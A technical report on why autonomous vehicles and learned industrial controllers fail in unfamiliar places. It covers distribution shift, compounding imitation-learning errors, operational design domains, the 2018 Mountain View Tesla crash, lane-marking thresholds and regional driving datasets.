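# How unfamiliar local conditions and poor local data make autonomous vehicles and factory controllers fail, and how to guard against it

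## What learned controllers assume about the place where they work

A learned controller is software that chooses a machine's actions using a model fitted to data, whereas older controllers follow rules that engineers wrote by hand. It can drive a driverless taxi, set the fuel feed of a kiln or decide the order of jobs on a production line. Its use on the roads is growing quickly. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, opened its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing it to 14 US cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026).

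A learned controller is trained on data from particular streets, seasons, machines and crews. Whether it works somewhere else depends on how closely the new place resembles the old ones, and on things outside the software, such as a working phone network or a technician on shift.

### From sensor readings to actions

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes an autonomous system as a loop with four steps: sense, understand, decide and act. Sensors record the surroundings. Perception software turns the recordings into things the system can reason about, such as a cyclist or the edge of a lane. Planning software predicts what may happen next and picks a course of action, and low-level controllers carry it out. By then the machine has moved, so the sensors record a slightly different scene and the loop runs again.

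In a car the readings come from cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light), wheel sensors and satellite positioning. The classical design, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes, passes them through a chain of separate modules. One module combines the readings with a stored map to locate the vehicle, another finds objects and estimates their speeds, a planner draws a path, and a control layer converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Engineers can debug or replace each module by itself. In an end-to-end design, they train the connected modules together and use errors in the final driving to correct the earlier stages too. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, notes that these systems still have plenty of internal structure and that they share training organised around the final plan.

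Waymo's system falls somewhere between the two designs. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a model in which one part fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, and a slower part interprets rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a physically clear lane. A decoder then predicts what other road users will do and generates a path. According to *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (Waymo, 2026), the system treats its detailed maps as one more input, a kind of memory, and a separate validation layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law.

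In imitation learning, engineers fit the model to records of a skilled operator's actions. In reinforcement learning, the model tries actions, usually in a simulator, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Waymo has used both. Few plant managers would let a model experiment on a live furnace, so factories have a reason to prefer offline reinforcement learning, which learns a control policy (a rule that assigns an action to each situation) from recorded operation alone. Whatever the method, the controller also needs local data, which is everything the system holds about one site, from training examples and maps to current sensor readings and staff rosters.

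### Driver assistance, driverless operation and the stated conditions

NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, sorts driving systems into levels in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. A Level 1 system helps with either steering or speed. A Level 2 system can control both at once, but the human driver must stay fully and continuously engaged. At Level 3, the system does all the driving in some circumstances, while a person stands ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no such person within its limited domain, and a Level 5 system would need none anywhere.

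For local conditions, the important difference between driver assistance and Level 4 automation is who deals with a situation the software cannot handle. With driver assistance, the driver does. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the industry standard that defines these levels, requires a Level 4 system to be able to bring itself to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state. The system may also call on remote assistance, people at a distance who answer its questions or suggest a path without driving the vehicle.

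A good record with driver assistance on a road is therefore weak evidence that a driverless car will cope there. The driver's small corrections keep the worst situations from developing, so those situations never appear in the record. Waymo similarly argues that human supervision can unconsciously smooth over novel situations. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning seems right.

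Every driving system below Level 5 has an operational design domain (ODD), which is the stated set of conditions, such as road type, weather and speed, that its makers designed it for. SAE International's examples include a vehicle that may operate only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph, and a freeway feature that requires slow traffic, fair weather and good lane markings. The same idea applies to a factory, where the conditions might be a range of raw materials and a minimum crew.

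An ODD describes the conditions a system is designed for, but the model may not have learned everything within it. A site can therefore meet every stated condition and still contain things the model handles badly. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A rare European sign is within the detector's ODD, unlike a Chinese sign, but the model may never learn it if only a few training images contain it. The training settings can also cause the detector to miss a sign even when the data for it were adequate.

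### Distribution shift

Engineers who build a model usually assume that the situations it meets in use come from the same distribution as those in its training data. Distribution shift is the failure of that assumption. Write X for the inputs that reach the controller and Y for the correct response. There is a shift when

P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_site(X, Y).

Since P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X), the difference can be in either factor. In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same, so the site produces unfamiliar inputs but the right response to each input is unchanged. If P(Y | X) changes, the right response to the same input is different, which is called concept shift.

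*The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) gives the example of a learned traffic-signal controller whose input is the number of vehicles in each lane. When traffic volumes change, the controller receives combinations of counts that were rare in training, which is called covariate shift. Concept shift would occur if a school opened beside the junction and the controller had no pedestrian sensor, because children need longer to cross and the same vehicle counts would then require different timing.

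Hodge and colleagues list some mundane causes, such as blurred cameras, heavier rain than the designers expected, and a module that calculates temperature in Celsius for a system that assumes Fahrenheit. They also classify importing a car built for US roads to the UK as covariate shift. That case seems to be only partly covariate shift, because the vehicles and road layouts are unfamiliar, but driving on the left also changes the correct response to a scene that the model has encountered many times.

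Collecting more examples from the new site, where possible, can correct covariate shift. Under concept shift the old examples are misleading, and adding more helps only if someone records the new correct responses. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that when the site's inputs fall outside everything in the training data, the usual measure of concept shift is not well defined, because the training data contain no response to compare with. The paper proposes a better-behaved measure and a way to estimate it from samples. But if no training trip included a flooded road, analysing those trips cannot reveal whether the learned response suits a flood.

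### Why small errors grow

Ross and Bagnell observed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that a learned policy influences the inputs on which it later has to act. A controller's mistake can therefore lead to more mistakes, whereas a model that sorts photographs can mislabel one without affecting the next. If a car drifts half a metre towards the kerb, its camera gets a view that a careful human driver rarely produced, so the training data hold few examples of how to respond. The car is then more likely to make another error, which may take it into an even less familiar situation.

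The classic result puts a number on this. Suppose that a policy trained by imitation makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the situations that the expert visited, that a task lasts T steps, and that each step costs between 0 and 1. If mistakes had no consequences for later steps, the expected extra cost would be about εT. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the guarantee that actually holds:

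J(learned) ≤ J(expert) + εT²,

where J is the expected total cost. Take ε = 0.001 and T = 100. Then εT is 0.1 and εT² is 10, a hundred times as much.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an intuition for the square. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the controller never recovers, it loses that step and all later ones, T − t + 1 in total. Adding this up for the same numbers gives an expected loss of about 4.9 steps, roughly half the bound. But about 90% of runs have no mistakes, and the rest lose about 51 of their 100 steps on average. Ten trial runs would all be free of mistakes more than a third of the time.

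The bound is a worst case. Some problems reach quadratic growth, but many controllers do far better, mainly because they can recover from mistakes. If a single wrong action never adds more than u to the total cost, given that the expert acts correctly afterwards, Ross and colleagues prove a bound of uTε. With u = 3, the bound falls from 10 to 0.3. However, ε must now be the error rate in the situations that the learned policy itself reaches. Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learned policy act, has the expert label each situation it reached with the correct action, adds these cases to the data and retrains the policy.

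Later work revises the estimate both up and down. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that with plain imitation and a suitable training objective, the estimate need grow only linearly with T if the expert is deterministic and one policy serves every step. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copy did no worse on longer tasks when scores were scaled for length. Their main analysis assumes that the model can represent the expert's policy exactly, which is doubtful if the human driver relied on something the sensors never recorded.

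Steering is harder to imitate because an angle is continuous, so no copy matches it exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that for smooth, deterministic policies the error in operation can exceed the error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even in a system that damps out disturbances on its own, and it also applies to offline reinforcement learning. On a test system built to be difficult, sending no commands eventually did better than every learned policy. Committing to short sequences of actions reduced the problem, as did a more flexible class of policies. They also prove that demonstrations limit the problem if they vary widely enough around the usual path, and a survey team collecting local data can influence that variation.

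These results all assume that the controller works in the same surroundings as the expert, but a new site can raise ε itself. If ε goes from 0.001 to 0.01, the quadratic bound in the example rises to 100, which is the maximum possible over 100 steps, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. Replaying recorded trips through the software will not reveal how errors build up, because the recorded traffic does not respond to the controller.

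### Four places where failure can start

Distribution shift is a property of data, and some failures at a new site have little to do with data. Someone preparing a site or investigating an incident needs to know where things first went wrong. There are four places to look, each with an invented example here:

1. The needed information is missing or wrong. A delivery van follows a map that shows a bridge as open. The county closed the bridge on Monday and nobody updated the map.
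2. The information is present, but the system does not recognise it. A road worker in a brown raincoat waves traffic back with a plank. The camera image is sharp, and the software labels the worker as a pedestrian waiting to cross.
3. The system recognises the situation but responds wrongly. A kiln controller correctly registers damp limestone and raises the fuel feed by the amount that suited the old quarry's stone. Stone from the new quarry cracks at that heat.
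4. The response is right, but the people, power or network it relies on are not there. A driverless taxi stops at a fallen tree and requests remote assistance. The valley has no mobile signal.

Missing information, failed recognition and wrong response follow the order of the sense-understand-decide loop. Missing support falls outside that loop, and more training data would not give the valley a signal. A strike at a factory is usually a case of missing support. A power cut, such as the one in San Francisco in December 2025, can fit more than one category, because dark traffic lights also reduce the information that reaches the car.

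It takes some judgement to distinguish missing information from failed recognition. If the paint on a road has worn away completely, the information is missing, and the remedy is to repaint the line or supply the lane's position from a map. If a faded line is still plain in the camera image but the software misses it, recognition has failed, and the developer has to retrain the model.

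## Stating the required conditions and checking roads against them

Each condition in an operational design domain (ODD) needs a threshold, a source of data that gives the value for the particular road, and an action to take when the value is unknown. For example, if a firm wants to run delivery vans with lane-keeping software on a country road with worn paint, the ODD should state how much wear is acceptable. "Clear lane markings" is too vague, because two surveyors can look at the same grey stripe and disagree about whether it is clear.

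### What the standards ask for

SAE J3016, the standard behind the automation levels, defines the ODD. The definition, reproduced in BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), also mentions geography, time of day and the presence or absence of particular road features. A manufacturer can satisfy it by naming lane markings as a condition, without giving any measure of them. The current edition of J3016 dates from April 2021. ISO/SAE publish a technically equivalent text, which ISO now lists for revision.

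ISO 34503 (*Road Vehicles*, 2023), which applies mainly to Level 3 and Level 4 systems, is more demanding. It sorts conditions into scenery (roads, signs, lane markings), environment (weather, light, connectivity) and moving elements (traffic and the vehicle itself), and requires whoever writes the ODD to give an objective measurement for every attribute. For example, the ODD of a system that can cope only with light rain should state a limit of 2.5 mm per hour, because a broad attribute such as "rainfall" covers everything under it, including storms. A zone likewise includes everything inside it unless the writer excludes something. Conditions can also depend on each other, as when a vehicle may drive at 70 km/h in the dry but only 40 km/h in rain.

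The ISO standard classifies lane markings only as clear, blurred, absent or temporary, so whoever writes the required conditions has to find the number that separates clear from blurred. The standard also has no test procedures or monitoring requirements for its attributes.

ISO distinguishes the operational design domain (ODD), which describes the conditions a system is designed for, from the target operational domain, which describes the place where it will be used. Checking a road means comparing the two. No ODD will cover everything a real place contains, so the standard calls for an objective boundary and a fallback manoeuvre when the vehicle crosses it. The vehicle or a dispatcher must also compare current conditions with the ODD during the trip.

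ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise even though no component has broken, because the specification left something out or the sensors and software were not good enough. An example is a camera that works as built but still loses a faded line. The standard also covers misuse that the manufacturer could have foreseen. Developers are supposed to look for conditions that trigger unsafe behaviour, test them, and keep searching for hazardous situations nobody has listed yet. If they find that white paint on pale concrete is a trigger, they should either change the design or add a condition to the ODD.

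Checking roads against the required conditions doesn't help if the road data are out of date, so the University of York's *Defining the operating environment* lists the availability and freshness of infrastructure data among the things an operational design domain (ODD) should contain.

### Mountain View, 2018

A fatal crash in California shows what can happen when a manufacturer states a condition but the software does not enforce it. On the morning of 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X was heading south on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, with Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 driver assistance, controlling the steering and speed. Ahead, an exit lane split off to the left. The diverging lanes were separated by a gore, a long triangle of pavement that traffic should stay out of, with a white line down each side and a concrete barrier at the far end. Along the first half of the gore, the line bordering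 the Tesla's lane had worn and faded, and the line on the far side was easier to see.

According to *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), a report by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, Autopilot steered left into the gore 5.9 seconds and about 170 metres before the end of the barrier. Two seconds later the car was roughly centred between the two lines, as if the gore were a lane. No longer detecting the car it had been following, it accelerated from 62 mph towards its set speed of 75. It hit the crash attenuator, a cushion in front of the barrier, at about 71 mph. The car gave no collision warning and did not brake. The driver did not brake or steer either, most likely because of a game on his phone, and he died in hospital. Another crash had crushed the attenuator 11 days earlier, and the NTSB concluded that he would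 most likely have survived if the state had repaired it.

Investigators could not establish exactly why the car steered left. Tesla's engineers suspected that the system had briefly lost its prediction of the lane line or had detected a stronger line on the far side of the gore. Bright sun was shining towards the camera, but the lines were easily visible to the human eye, and the NTSB attributed the error to limitations of the vision software. It also found that the lack of striping inside the gore likely did not contribute. That finding covers only the optional chevrons, which California added in July 2018, and does not rule out the worn edge line as a factor.

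Tesla had told owners that the steering function was for highways with a centre divider, clear lane markings and no cross-traffic, and that they should not use it where markings were "absent, faded, or ambiguous". But the software would run on any road where it could detect lane markings. Tesla provided no measure of "faded" and no action to go with it. The company argued that ODD limits do not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment. The NTSB rejected this argument and called continued use outside the intended conditions foreseeable. It repeated an earlier recommendation that Tesla restrict the system to the conditions it was designed for.

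The car had already steered left on 27 February and 19 March, in what appears to have been the same place, and each time the driver corrected it within two seconds. On 19 March he texted a friend that Autopilot had nearly made him hit the median again. The vehicle's log held no GPS positions, so investigators inferred the location from his commuting routine. A firm that logs the position of each driver correction can find such a spot without waiting for a road survey.

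### Writing conditions that someone can check

The table gives part of an ODD for the imagined delivery van. Its main measure of paint is retroreflectivity, how much light from the headlights a marking reflects back towards the vehicle, in millicandelas per square metre per lux, or mcd/(m²·lx). The rain limit is ISO's example. The other thresholds are illustrative, and a real operator would have to test them with its own vehicle.

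| Condition | Threshold | Source of data | If the value is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retroreflectivity of both lane lines | At least 150 mcd/(m²·lx) | Reflectometer survey, at most six months old | The driver steers on that section |
| Gaps in a line on a curve | None longer than 10 m | Video from the same survey | The driver steers on that curve |
| Daytime detection | Both lines tracked throughout | Recorded drive in the same van model, both directions | No automated steering by day |
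| Lateral acceleration on curves | At most 2.7 m/s² at the planned speed | Road authority's curve radii and banking | The driver steers on that curve |
| Rain | Less than 2.5 mm per hour | Sensor on the van, weather radar | Assume heavier rain; the driver steers |
| Roadworks | None on the route | Authority's bulletin from the same day | Take another route, or the driver steers |

A road section passes only if every value is known and within its threshold. Accepting unknown values could let unsuitable roads through, since the roads with the poorest records often have the poorest paint.

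The survey also needs a stricter limit than the road itself, because instruments have errors and paint goes on wearing after the surveyors leave:

required survey reading = limit in use + measurement error + monthly wear × months to the next survey.

If the limit is 150, the measurement error is 10 and the loss is 5 a month, readings from a survey done every six months must be at least 150 + 10 + 30 = 190. The error depends on the instrument, and wear depends on traffic and snowploughs, so the operator should estimate both locally.

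Averages can hide the worst spots. If 80 metres of a line measure 200 and the remaining 20 metres are bare, the average over the 100 metres is 160, and the section passes. *Research on Reliability of Vehicle Line Detection and Lane Keeping Systems* (2025), from Vilnius, suggests that a gap of about this length can make a car leave its lane. In a simulation at 60 km/h, a lane-keeping car crossed a gap of 19.52 m on a bend and recovered the line after swinging up to half a metre sideways. With a gap of 20.71 m on a nearly identical bend, it left the lane. The exact cut-off applies only to that simulated controller, but at 60 km/h a car covers 20 metres in 1.2 seconds, which leaves a driver little time to notice and react.

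Some operators may need more than a pass-or-fail check. *Operational Design Domain Requirements for Improved Performance of Lane Assistance Systems* (Reddy, Farah and colleagues, 2020) translates results from a field test in the Netherlands into high, medium and low levels of service. An operator could allow full speed at the high level, reduced speed at the medium level and only manual driving at the low level. Lane detection was worst at night in rain under streetlights, a combination that separate limits for rain and darkness might miss. In a poster on the work, Reddy (2020) recommends removing distracting "lines" such as asphalt repair patches, which a survey that measures only the paint would not record.

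### How much paint a camera needs

In *Interaction of road, traffic and environment in the operational design domain*, Ghaderi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) studied 9,351 sections of two-lane rural road in six combinations of light and weather. They used a Mobileye 6.0, a camera-based system that grades the quality of its own lane detection, and related its grades to retroreflectivity, road geometry, weather and traffic. The change from low-quality detection mostly occurred at a retroreflectivity between 120 and 150 mcd/(m²·lx), though it was less evident on sharp curves and in rain.

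Their best model predicted the detection grade with an accuracy of 0.81, so it misclassified about one section in five. An operator should worry about poor sections classified as good, but the overall accuracy does not show how many of the errors were of this kind. The team also generated synthetic examples of the rarer grades to balance the classes. This helps a model learn rare cases, but it is another reason to test the model on local roads before relying on it.

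A factor can predict detection without causing it, so Ghaderi and colleagues also used double machine learning. This method predicts both the factor, such as retroreflectivity, and the outcome from the other recorded variables, then measures how the two sets of prediction errors are related. After this adjustment, brighter markings and wider lanes were still associated with better detection, and rain, darkness and tighter curves with worse detection. Oddly, higher speed was also associated with better detection. The method can adjust only for recorded features, so this may be because people drive faster on roads that are better in ways that weren't recorded.

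These results all come from one Mobileye product, and another manufacturer's camera may have different paint requirements. The grades measure only detection, so they do not show whether a vehicle would have stayed in its lane. The van's limit of 150 is a sensible starting point for testing, but it is the upper end of the range for a different camera.

Retroreflectivity measures how markings look in headlights. Biermeier, Kemper and colleagues (2025), in *Machine detectability of road markings analysed with classical image processing techniques*, examined nine 100-metre segments of a German motorway by day and night, on dry and damp surfaces. They outlined the markings in each image by hand and calculated how strongly they stood out. Retroreflectivity consistently predicted detectability in camera images at night. By day, the usual daytime measure, which records how a marking reflects diffuse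 light, did not predict it reliably, so the van's daytime condition is a recorded drive. One author works for the road-marking firm Swarco, though the finding that a standard industry measure fails by day does little to promote the firm.

The layout of lane markings seems to matter less than their condition, with some exceptions. Minnesota's transport department, MnDOT, drove four vehicles with different assistance systems over a range of markings and found no evidence that line width, contrast pattern or the ratio of stripe to gap affected the systems. The vehicles lost some tracking on lower-quality markings. They also often made unintended lane shifts at turn lanes and ramps that had no dotted line across the opening. A separate camera system detected some patterns better at night, including longer stripes with shorter gaps.

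### Where production cars fail to keep their lane

*OpenLKA* (Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues, 2025) recorded both how cars detect lane lines and how they then follow them. The dataset holds 389.1 hours of driving in 62 car models. Three drivers collected most of it around Tampa, Florida, in 19 rental models, using lane-keeping assist wherever feasible. Volunteers around the world supplied the rest. A windscreen device logged video and the car's internal messages without controlling the car, while Openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system, estimated the car's position between the lines.

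A companion study, *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), defined a significant deviation as more than 0.25 m from the lane centre, and a critical failure as more than 0.65 m or any disengagement of the system. In good conditions on nearly straight roads, the cars stayed within 0.2 m of the centre. The failures fell into three groups.

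- **Perception.** On a pale road with white lines, a car drifted 0.4 m to the right and then 0.8 m to the left, just as a large truck was passing on the left. The driver had to take over.
- **Planning.** At a merge, a Hyundai Ioniq 5 detected the lane clearly but still moved 0.4 m to the left, and the system later disengaged. A Ford Mach-E stayed centred where a lane split off, although detection there is difficult. The researchers guess that its software follows whichever line continues unchanged.
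- **Control.** On a sharp left-hand bend, an Ioniq 5 ended up 1.2 m too far to the right. The probable reason is a safety limit on steering torque or on how quickly the wheel may turn, which kept the car from building up enough lateral acceleration.

The groups matter to a site survey because they need different remedies. New paint can help with perception but cannot raise a torque limit. In the data, human drivers tended to move towards the inside of a bend, which left them room for error, while the assistance systems kept to the centre and drifted outwards.

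The study does not measure how often lane keeping fails. Wang and colleagues selected the cases with large deviations or disengagements, then sampled a comparable amount of normal driving for comparison, so their selection determined the proportion of failures. The dataset paper attributes more than 60% of recorded disengagements to poor visibility of the markings or road. Because this figure is a share of failures on routes chosen partly for their difficulty, it does not give the risk per kilometre on an ordinary road.

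The smaller deviations are also somewhat uncertain because the position estimates come from Openpilot's vision model, not from a surveyed reference. Wang and colleagues checked that changes in the estimated position matched the car's measured sideways speed, but that check would not detect a constant error. The fitted relation between deviation and curvature has a constant term of 0.214 m, which is close to the 0.25 m limit even on a straight road. Some of that offset may be how the cars actually drive, and some may be measurement error. Such an error would matter much less for the 0.65 m limit.

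The team also trained two models, each built from many decision trees, that used road and weather conditions to predict normal operation, deviation or disengagement. The risk of deviation rose markedly above a curvature of 0.006 per metre (a radius of about 167 m), and reliable operation typically degraded above 60.7 mph (98 km/h). Copying these into an ODD as two independent limits would be a mistake, because a car at both thresholds would need a lateral acceleration of 27.1² × 0.006 ≈ 4.4 m/s², far more than lane-keeping systems normally supply.

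The speed result is consistent with the Mobileye study, where faster driving went with better detection, because a camera can detect the line on a fast road while the steering fails to follow it.

### A worn curve with two problems

For example, a survey of a bend with a radius of 150 m, on a road with an 80 km/h speed limit, finds that the lane lines measure 90 mcd/(m²·lx). The markings fail because the van's minimum is 150, and 90 is below the whole 120–150 range.

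The curve needs its own calculation. On a flat bend the lateral acceleration is a = v²/R, with v in metres per second:

- at 80 km/h, 22.2² / 150 ≈ 3.3 m/s²
- at 70 km/h, 19.4² / 150 ≈ 2.5 m/s².

The van's limit is 2.7, so it fails at 80 km/h, where the figure is 3.3, and passes at 70. This bend needs both repainting and a lower speed. With new paint alone, the van would see the line but still run wide of it at 80 km/h. At 70 km/h it would be able to follow the line, but it might not find it with the paint still at 90.

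UN Regulation 79, on steering equipment, leads to a similar result. It caps the maximum lateral acceleration that a manufacturer may specify for a passenger car's lane-keeping function at 3 m/s², which corresponds to about 76 km/h on this bend. A manufacturer may specify less, so 2.5 m/s² can be under the cap and still exceed a particular vehicle's limit. The operator has to obtain the figure for that vehicle.

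The cap has been disputed. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2019), an entry on a site that tracks vehicle regulation, records a proposal to change the values and to let a car slow down on the curve during the test. The site also records that when a revised proposal on the maximum came before the UN working group, the Netherlands objected that it could lead to confusion about modes and to overreliance. France, the UK and the European Commission supported the proposal, and the group put it on hold. Newer driver assistance may come under UN Regulation 171 instead, so an operator should check which regulation and amendment its vehicle was approved under. These UN rules do not bind manufacturers in the United States.

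Banking provides part of the lateral acceleration needed in a curve, so the steering has to supply v²/R − gβ, where β is the banking angle in radians. A 5% bank subtracts about 0.5 m/s², which lowers the demand on the steering at 80 km/h to 2.8 m/s². Banking in the wrong direction adds the same amount.

The other detail is how suddenly the bend begins. Wang and colleagues assume that steering torque is proportional to lateral acceleration. At constant speed on a road whose banking does not change, the torque then has to rise at a rate of

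dT/dt ≈ K · v³ · d(1/R)/dx,

where K is a constant of the car and d(1/R)/dx is how fast the curvature changes along the road. One factor of v appears because the car reaches the tighter part sooner, and the other two come from v²/R. Slowing from 80 to 70 km/h therefore reduces the lateral acceleration by 23% but the required torque rate by 33%. A bend that tightens abruptly can defeat a steering system that would manage the same radius after a gentle approach, so the survey should record the approach as well as the tightest point.

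Repainting the bend and lowering the speed in the van's route file do not change the bend's curvature of 0.0067 per metre, which is above the 0.006 at which deviations became more likely. The Mobileye study also found no clear paint threshold for such sharp curves. The firm should therefore drive the bend with a safety driver in both directions, by day and by night, before opening it to automated steering. If the van still runs wide, the bend stays outside the ODD.

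### Should authorities repaint, or should vehicles cope?

One argument for repainting is that better lines help all the cars already on the road at once, including the many with older lane-keeping software, and help human drivers too. The WA Government's *Automated Driving Lane departure Warning LDW project report* (2021) offers some support. It found that lane-departure warning worked on rural roads with suitable markings, and that Western Australia's well-maintained lines were more than adequate, but it did not determine the minimum contrast or retroreflectivity. Wang and colleagues also raise fairness, since rural roads often lack consistent markings and their users may miss out on the safety benefits unless the infrastructure improves.

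MnDOT's researchers recommended 12.5-foot stripes with 37.5-foot gaps instead of 10-foot stripes with 40-foot gaps. The pattern still repeats every 50 feet, so crews can make the change cheaply when they next repaint, without resurfacing the road. Deegan and Jenkin (2026), in *Recommendations for Road Markings to Improve Machine Vision in Autonomous Driving*, want standards to include requirements for machine vision as well as human vision. They also warn that high retroreflectivity can cause automated perception to fail.

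There is also a case for improving the vehicles. Snow covers paint, and heavy rain or low sun can hide even a line that was repainted last week, so a vehicle has to deal with those conditions whatever the road authority does. At Mountain View, a person could see the lines that the software did not follow. The Ford and the Hyundai both met lanes that merged or split, and one handled them much better than the other. A software improvement can also reach a whole fleet, while new paint improves one road until it wears away.

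Approval tests give manufacturers little reason to improve how their cars handle worn lane markings. According to *Research on Reliability of Vehicle Line Detection and Lane Keeping Systems*, the EU's lane-departure warning requirement applies to straight driving on dry roads with clear markings. A car can meet it and still cope poorly with the roads whose markings are most worn.

How long the dispute lasts depends on whether newer driving models still need the lines, and some evidence suggests they need them less. On the same drives, Openpilot's end-to-end model, using its own windscreen camera, reported consistently higher confidence in its lane detection than the cars' built-in systems, many of which, the researchers say, use older algorithms. But the camera may explain part of the difference, and higher confidence does not necessarily mean higher accuracy. Because the study used Openpilot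 as its reference, it could not independently show where Openpilot was wrong. Faded lines also reduced detection confidence. Waymo's vehicles, which use lidar and detailed maps as well as cameras, have other ways to locate a lane when the paint is gone, if the map is current.

Newer software may even use paint more. Tesla told the NTSB that striping inside the gore would not have changed the car's behaviour in 2018, but might help later versions distinguish a gore from a lane. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would mean driving one of the newer models over the same road before and after repainting, in the same light and weather, and comparing its path with a surveyed lane centre.

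For now, road authorities have good reason to repaint worn lines on bends, ramps and junctions, where the lane-keeping failures were worst and human drivers would benefit too. The manufacturer is still responsible for making its vehicle detect a missing line and respond safely. An operator starting service next month cannot wait for the road authority or the manufacturer to act, so it has to judge the van and the road as they are.

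## Collecting local data for rural and low-resource settings

The checks on the delivery van's bend required a paved road with lane lines to measure and an authority that keeps records. Many roads in rural areas and poorer countries have neither, and driving software has usually been trained on very few roads like them. *Bringing Automated Driving Systems to Rural Roadways*, an article about a field trial in Iowa, notes that the hazards of rural driving, such as unpaved or unclearly marked roads, sharp turns and animals, appear least in training data because developers gather most of it in cities.

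### What the data lack

Most research on automated driving relies on three datasets, KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, which come from a few cities in the US, Germany and Singapore. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of street-scene datasets, found none from Africa, South America or Central Asia among the 59 it sorted by country, and very little rural driving. But a wider search in *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (Yoo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found 647 papers since 2012 that introduce a real-world driving dataset, with nearly 50 countries and every inhabited continent represented.

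Local data often exist, but few people use them. Download links break, the students who maintained the files graduate, and each dataset needs its own converter. An operator should still search for existing data before paying to collect more. Rural operators will find less data, since even *CROWD* (2026), a global dashcam dataset, covers urban driving.

India has several driving datasets. The Indian Driving Dataset has 20,000 images from 182 drives on urban and rural roads in and around Hyderabad and Bengaluru, with 34 kinds of label (*Solving Scene Understanding for Autonomous Navigation in Unstructured Environments*, 2025). *Eyes All Around* (2026) adds 5,200 hand-labelled lidar frames from dense traffic in Bengaluru. Its recordings include auto-rickshaws, the three-wheeled taxis common in Indian cities, but its labels cover only six classes (car, pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist, truck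 and bus), so a detector trained on them cannot classify an auto-rickshaw correctly. This also affects the planning software, which predicts a vehicle's next move partly from its type.

Some gaps in the data are harder to spot from a list of labels. A gravel road has no painted line or kerb, so two people labelling the same image may put its edge in different places. Drivers also behave differently from place to place. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) warns that a model trained on US highways may predict implausible behaviour in the dense, mixed traffic of South and Southeast Asian cities.

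### Training in one region and driving in another

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) measured how moving a driving model to another country affects its path error, the distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took. The researchers trained SparseDrive, an end-to-end planner, only on the Boston part of the nuScenes dataset and tested it in three districts of Singapore. They then repeated the test with a method that adapts the model during use, without a local training set.

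| Test location | Path error, original (m) | Path error, adapted (m) | Collision rate, original (%) | Collision rate, adapted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 | – | 0.01 | – |
| Holland Village | 1.32 | 1.25 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| One-North | 1.06 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Queenstown | 1.08 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Path error roughly doubled in Singapore, and adaptation recovered between a tenth and about a third of the lost accuracy. Some of the loss is probably due to concept shift, since Singapore drives on the left. The scores come from recorded trips, so they don't include any build-up of errors.

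Local training data made a much larger difference in Bengaluru, though in a simpler task, detecting vehicles from roadside cameras. In *BMD-45*, Sharma, Mhatre and colleagues (2026) compared detectors trained on Chinese highway footage with detectors trained on Bengaluru images. They scored each detector from 0 to 100% on how well it found vehicles, named them correctly and drew tight boxes around them. The score was 33.6% with the Chinese footage and 83.8% with the Bengaluru images, and a large gap remained after the team allowed for vehicle types missing from the Chinese labels.

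*The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (Sharma, Mhatre and colleagues, 2025), an earlier release from the same group, reports a narrower comparison, limited to cars, buses and trucks. The best detector scored 0.40 with training on a general photo collection and 0.67 after training on local images. Unfamiliar vehicle types cannot explain that gap. Camera angle may explain part of it, because the local images show traffic from pole-mounted cameras, so the gain would probably be different for a dashcam.

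Test scores from the training region can be too high. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) compared planners whose training drives passed close to the test scenes with planners whose training drives did not. In one Las Vegas scene, the nearby training drives followed a slight bend that neither the camera images nor the lane centrelines showed. The planners trained on those drives also followed the bend, apparently because they had memorised the road, while the others went straight and hit a vehicle. An operator should therefore keep whole roads or villages out of the training data and use them for testing.

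### Two rural field trials

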